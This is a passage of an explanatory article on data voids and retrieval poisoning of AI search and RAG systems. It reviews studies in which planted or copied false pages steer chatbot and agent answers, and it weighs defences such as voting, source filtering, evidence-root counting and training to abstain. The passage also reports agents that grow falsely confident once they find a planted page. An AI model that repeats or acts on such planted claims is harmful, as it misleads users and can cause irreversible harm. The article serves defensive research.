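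The measure that Mannino and colleagues propose needs more changes. An outsider usually can't see the order in which a chatbot received its sources, and that order may not matter as much to a chatbot as it does to a person scanning a list. A mitigator could instead ask the chatbot the same question many times and count how many answers repeat the false claim, correct it or express doubt. One answer wouldn't be enough, because Mistral's answers about the village of Volnoye varied so much.

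Filling voids should carry over best to models that search, since they can use a good page as soon as their search system finds it. But the publisher has to let the system read the page. A study of more than 14,000 search results, described in NJIT's *Data Scientists Say It's Not You, It's Google*, found that Google's AI summaries left out information from better sources that restrict the company's AI training crawlers.

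The system also has to recognise the page as a correction, or it may count it as further support for the claim, as may have happened with the hot-dog champion. Fact-checkers have a data format for this, ClaimReview, which separates the claim from the fact-checker's conclusion. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, says in *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here's how* that Google has stopped supporting ClaimReview in search. It complains that Google's results now jumble the text of its articles, so incorrect information appears next to links to its site.

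In December 2025 Philly Daily, a regional news site, reported that Google had added notices to AI Overviews on sensitive or high-impact subjects, reminding people that the summaries can be wrong and that they should check trusted sources. These notices differ from the old banner because, as described, they depend on the subject of the question rather than the quality of the sources. A parent might see one whether they asked about Ulvexa or a thoroughly tested medicine. Someone who asked why the small aircraft at an airshow were red probably wouldn't see one.

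## Why retrieval defences weaken when only the attacker has written

Google's notices depend on the subject of a question, but a RAG system can also examine the documents it retrieves. It can filter out suspicious ones, rank them by the reputation of their source, answer from each one separately and take a vote among the answers, or decline to answer when the documents offer too little support. Filtering, ranking and voting help a system choose honest documents over false ones, so they only work if it has retrieved some honest ones. In a data void, the best a system can usually do is decline, and researchers have found it hard to teach systems to do that.

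| Defence | Works if | In a data void |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | False documents look different from honest ones | A well-written false page passes, and removing it leaves nothing |
| Ranking by reputation | Reputable sites cover the subject and don't carry the attacker's text | No reputable site covers it, or the attacker has posted on one |
| Voting | Independent honest sources outnumber the attacker's | Only the attacker's pages vote |
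| Declining to answer | The system can tell that its support is thin | One confident page or a few copies can look like enough |

### Five false texts among millions

Much of the research on these defences starts with a collection that already holds honest texts. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, took 100 questions with known answers and chose a wrong answer to each. They had GPT-4 write five short texts supporting each wrong answer, then added these to a collection of about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. A RAG system using PaLM 2, a Google model, gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the questions, and to 99 and 91 per cent with two larger collections.

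The system gave the model only the five texts that best matched each question, and about 96 per cent of these came from the attacker. The collection held millions of honest texts, but the model saw hardly any of them, so the attack in effect created a small data void.

Retrieving more texts partly remedies a void of this kind. When the team retrieved 50 texts per question instead of five, the attacker's share of them fell to about a tenth, and the attack's success rate on one collection dropped from 99 to 41 per cent. In a real data void, the other 45 texts would be about something else, so they would offer no competing answer.

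Other defences helped less. Rewording the question before searching lowered the attack's success rate from 97 to 87 per cent. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because GPT-4 had worded each false text differently. A filter for unnatural prose could not have caught the false texts without also discarding many legitimate ones.

The setting differs from a data void in two other ways. Zou and colleagues put their texts straight into the collection, which is easier than publishing a web page and waiting for a search engine to index and rank it. But their questions had correct answers, which the system gave 70 per cent of the time without the attack, so the false texts had to displace something true, which the Ulvexa pages don't have to do. An attacker also may not need five texts, since *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports effective attacks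 with one per question.

### When the attacker holds the majority

Voting limits the damage any one document can do. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) divide the retrieved passages into groups and have the model answer from each group separately, so a false passage can spoil only its own group's answer. The answers are then combined, for example by counting the keywords in them and basing the final answer on those that appear often.

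The researchers mostly tested this with one malicious passage among ten. The attacks' success rate fell from over 90 per cent to about 10. Without an attack, the defended system was about as accurate as an ordinary one on one set of questions (71 per cent compared with 69). For 38 per cent of those questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the malicious passage contained.

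Suppose a system retrieves ten pages, two of them false pages from an attacker, and chooses the answer that the most pages support. If all eight honest pages address the question, the correct answer wins by eight to two. If only three do, it still wins by three to two. If only one does, the attacker's answer wins by two to one.

Now suppose the question is about Ulvexa, and the search returns one planted page and nine pages of filler. None of the filler answers the question, so the attacker's answer wins the vote one to nothing. If the attacker has published three copies under different names, it wins three to nothing. A system that measures agreement would rate this unanimous result as more reliable than the eight-to-two vote for a true claim.

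If $h$ is the number of independent honest sources that answer the question, and $a$ is the number of the attacker's sources that the system counts separately, the vote is safe only when

$$h>a$$

Xiang and colleagues state essentially this condition, and add that without it even a person couldn't answer accurately from the retrieved passages alone. They consider it realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. But in a data void $h$ is zero, so the attacker does control them all and needs only a single page to do it.

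A system could also require a minimum number of votes, $t$, before it answers. When $h=0$, it repeats the attacker's claim if $a\ge t$ and declines otherwise, so no value of $t$ makes it produce the truth. A higher minimum forces the attacker to publish more pages, but it also stops the system from answering questions about a festival that only one local newspaper covers.

Adding models to the vote doesn't add sources. In an experiment with several agents that shared one feed, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50 per cent both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the reports.

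### Filters built for crude spam

Existing filters work very well against older forms of manipulation. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, collected 1,000 real websites that had reached Google's top 50 results through black-hat search optimisation, meaning tricks that break search engines' rules. They ran the matching queries three times each on nine AI search systems. The systems blocked 99.78 per cent of these attacks, mostly because their searches didn't return the site.

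Some of this protection was accidental. ChatGPT didn't search for 75.8 per cent of the queries, and in over two-thirds of those cases it had interpreted the query as a statement rather than a search request.

The sites were also easier to exclude than a page written for a data void. In 400 of the 1,000 cases, the query was a popular search term unrelated to the page. Most of the AI systems reword queries before searching. When the team tried reworded queries on Google, 98 per cent no longer led to the manipulated site. A reworded question about Ulvexa would still contain the name, and the planted pages are about Ulvexa.

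A second experiment came closer to a data void. The team built 450 websites for invented brands and asked the systems to recommend products using only the team's own domain, so every page the systems could find was planted. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the sites, but six of the other seven systems included some of the sites in their final answers. The paper reports which styles of page had the largest share of the successes (pages with short paragraphs often did best), but not how many attempts succeeded, so the result can't be compared with the 99.78 per cent.

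Most of the systems also favoured well-known domains, which helps when such sites have covered the subject. Chen, Hong and colleagues warn that this preference can backfire if an attacker gets a comment or a redirect onto a reputable site. Liu and colleagues showed that outsiders can post on many of the platforms that AI search services cite most. A system that judges a page by its domain would treat an attacker's post on one of these platforms as reputable.

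### Copies that look like separate sources

A vote also fails if the system counts one source several times, which can happen with copied citations. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) therefore traces each source to its "evidence root". Two sources are independent only if they rest on separate acts of gathering evidence, such as different interviews or measurements. Ten reposts of a press release share one root, and a page that summarises other outlets adds no new root.

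*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) turns this into a formal rule. If $R_u$ and $R_v$ are the sets of original sources behind claims $u$ and $v$, the claims are independent only if

$$R_u\neq\varnothing,\qquad R_v\neq\varnothing,\qquad R_u\cap R_v=\varnothing$$

By this rule, three Ulvexa pages that cite the same invented study count once. But an attacker can invent three studies, and a system that reads only the pages can't detect that one person made them all up. A model can also give a claim more weight without proof of where it comes from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found in experiments that naming a source changed how much a message counted, even when nothing in the exchange confirmed that source.

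Counting roots can also put honest sources at a disadvantage. If eight newspapers print the same agency report, they share one root, so a single planted page would tie with them.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how reworded copies of a false claim affected answers to 1,114 questions that required several linked facts. The agents could search 21 million Wikipedia passages up to four times per question. The team added up to eight copies and left the passage with the right answer in place. Across five ordinary models and seven agents trained to search, eight copies overturned 58 to 73 per cent of the answers that had been correct without them.

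The team then compared several defences on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The middle columns show how many correct answers the copies overturned, and the last shows how often the model declined when the team removed the evidence for the right answer:

| Defence | One copy | Eight copies | Declined without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 58.8% | 49.2% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 41.3% | 63.0% | 46.7% |
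| Merging pages with a shared template | 44.9% | 59.4% | 46.8% |
| TrustRAG, which removes clusters of similar passages | 35.4% | 22.8% | 48.0% |
| MADAM-RAG, in which several agents debate the documents | 7.4% | 48.4% | 84.4% |
| EchoSpec, which trains the agent to search past copies | 14.3% | 28.9% | 37.6% |

TrustRAG did better against eight copies than against one, presumably because a single page doesn't form a cluster. TrustRAG would probably do little against an attacker who fills a void with one page, as in the Abu Dhabi experiment. MADAM-RAG resisted a single copy very well, but it declined 76 per cent of the questions even when there were no false copies.

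EchoSpec trains an agent to keep searching until it reaches the original passage. With eight copies, the trained agent found that passage for 25.8 per cent of the questions, up from 7.1 per cent. This skill is useful on Wikipedia, but it can't help when no original exists.

Guerra and colleagues leave open how much more often an attack with several pages per void would succeed, but the Cornell Tech experiment with altered Reddit threads gives a hint. According to Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend*, up to 62 per cent of reports mentioned the invented name when the agents had retrieved several altered pages, compared with at most 51 per cent when they had retrieved one.

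### What it costs to decline

The last column of the table is the closest Yang and colleagues came to testing a data void, but none of their ten test conditions combined missing evidence with an attacker's false copies. When the evidence was missing and there were no false copies, the model trained with EchoSpec declined to answer less often than the untrained model. It also declined 27.8 per cent of the questions when the evidence was available, so removing the evidence changed that rate by only about ten percentage points.

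Part of the difficulty comes from how developers train search agents. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If the probability that its answer is right is $p$, answering pays when

$$p-(1-p)\lambda>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Ordinary training gives no penalty for a wrong answer, so $\lambda$ is 0 and any guess is worth making. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, the share of questions it declined when the evidence had been removed fell from 47 per cent to between 3 and 14 per cent within 100 training steps. EchoSpec sets $\lambda$ at 0.1, which still makes an answer worthwhile when $p$, the probability that it is correct, is just over 9 per cent. For a question about a child's medicine, a developer might want the agent to answer only when $p$ is above 90 per cent, which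 would require a $\lambda$ of 9. But the agent estimates $p$ from what it has read, and a convincing false page can raise that estimate above any threshold a developer would choose.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, measured the price of declining more often. Their method, AWA-RL, also trains Qwen2.5-7B, but it rewards the model more for declining questions it would probably get wrong. For every 1,000 questions about Wikipedia material, their averages work out roughly as follows:

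| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for declining | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| Balanced setting | 529 | 279 | 192 |
| Strictest setting | 458 | 159 | 383 |

The balanced setting avoids 157 wrong answers and loses 23 right ones, which is a good trade-off for most purposes. The strictest setting avoids another 120 wrong answers but loses 71 more right ones. Simpler methods can fail badly, as when a model with no preparatory training and a fixed reward of just 0.05 for declining soon declined 99.9 per cent of the questions.

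This training teaches the model which questions are hard for it, but not to notice when all its evidence comes from one author. A planted page makes a hard question look easy. The benefit may also depend on the test. When Yang and colleagues ran a released AWA-RL agent with its own prompt, it never declined to answer a question whose evidence they had removed, and eight false copies overturned 58.6 per cent of its correct answers. It is unclear why these results differ from the original ones.

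Zhang, Fan and colleagues also warn that such a model might refuse more questions about minority cultures and topics in less common languages, because models tend to know less about them. These subjects already have more data voids, so the people who ask about them could lose correct answers as well as false ones.

An agent that can take actions also has to decline before it takes a harmful one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out that many important actions are irreversible, so recognising a mistake later doesn't repair it. A chatbot can withdraw what it wrote about Ulvexa, but an agent that has installed a malicious package can't take back the passwords it sent out.

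### Whether longer searches help

A system can respond to thin evidence by searching for more. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) proposes doing this automatically when a model declines to answer. But a planted page can end the search before the model detects a problem.

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, published in March 2026, describes tests on two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. For each of 641 difficult questions from BrowseComp, the researchers wrote a false document that appeared to meet every condition in the question. When they inserted it directly into the results of one of the agent's first five searches, the agent gave the attacker's answer about 80 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell from over 20 per cent to almost zero.

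They then placed one false document per question among more than 100,000 ordinary ones, where the agent might or might not find it. The larger model gave the attacker's answer to 22.9 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9 to 9.0 per cent. An attack using three less specific false documents per question succeeded 18.5 per cent of the time.

If the 80 per cent rate also held when agents found the false document themselves, they must have found it for only about 29 per cent of the questions. Most of the protection would then have come from agents not finding the document. An agent that searches for a term the attacker invented will probably find the attacker's page, so the forced test is the better guide to a data void, although real attackers can seldom match every detail of a question. Salesforce also uses the post to promote its own protective software.

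In both tests, agents that found false documents made fewer searches and reported more confidence. They stopped looking for the answer and tried to confirm the one they had. They often gave that answer even when they found no support for it. So users can't rely on an agent's stated confidence to reveal a void.

Forcing an agent to keep searching helped only a little. When Yang and colleagues made an agent called Search-R1 search at least three times, eight copies still overturned 55.5 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 69.1 per cent without the rule. A larger model did not help either. The rate was 61 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 63 per cent for the 32-billion one. These models are small and older, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of December 2026.

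In the same experiment, once agents had retrieved the original passage, eight copies of the false one misled them no more often than a single copy did. The agents could weigh a second source reasonably well if they reached it, so a longer search is worthwhile when such a source exists. In a data void there is no second source, and further searching finds only copies and filler.

A strong model could still treat a long search that finds nothing as evidence. A supplement on sale for children would normally have shop listings, reviews and perhaps an entry with a regulator. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thorough search would find independent traces of 90 per cent of real supplements but only 30 per cent of real village festivals. Finding none would cut the odds that Ulvexa is real to a tenth of what they were, but would cut the festival's odds by only 30 per cent. A model that can estimate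 how much coverage to expect could therefore treat Ulvexa as doubtful without dismissing the festival. This works only if the search is thorough, and an attacker could plant listings and reviews too.

Some current models notice missing confirmation at least sometimes, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in GDI's audit. But GDI didn't vary how long the models searched, and nobody appears to have compared short and long searches in a data void using the strongest models of late 2026.
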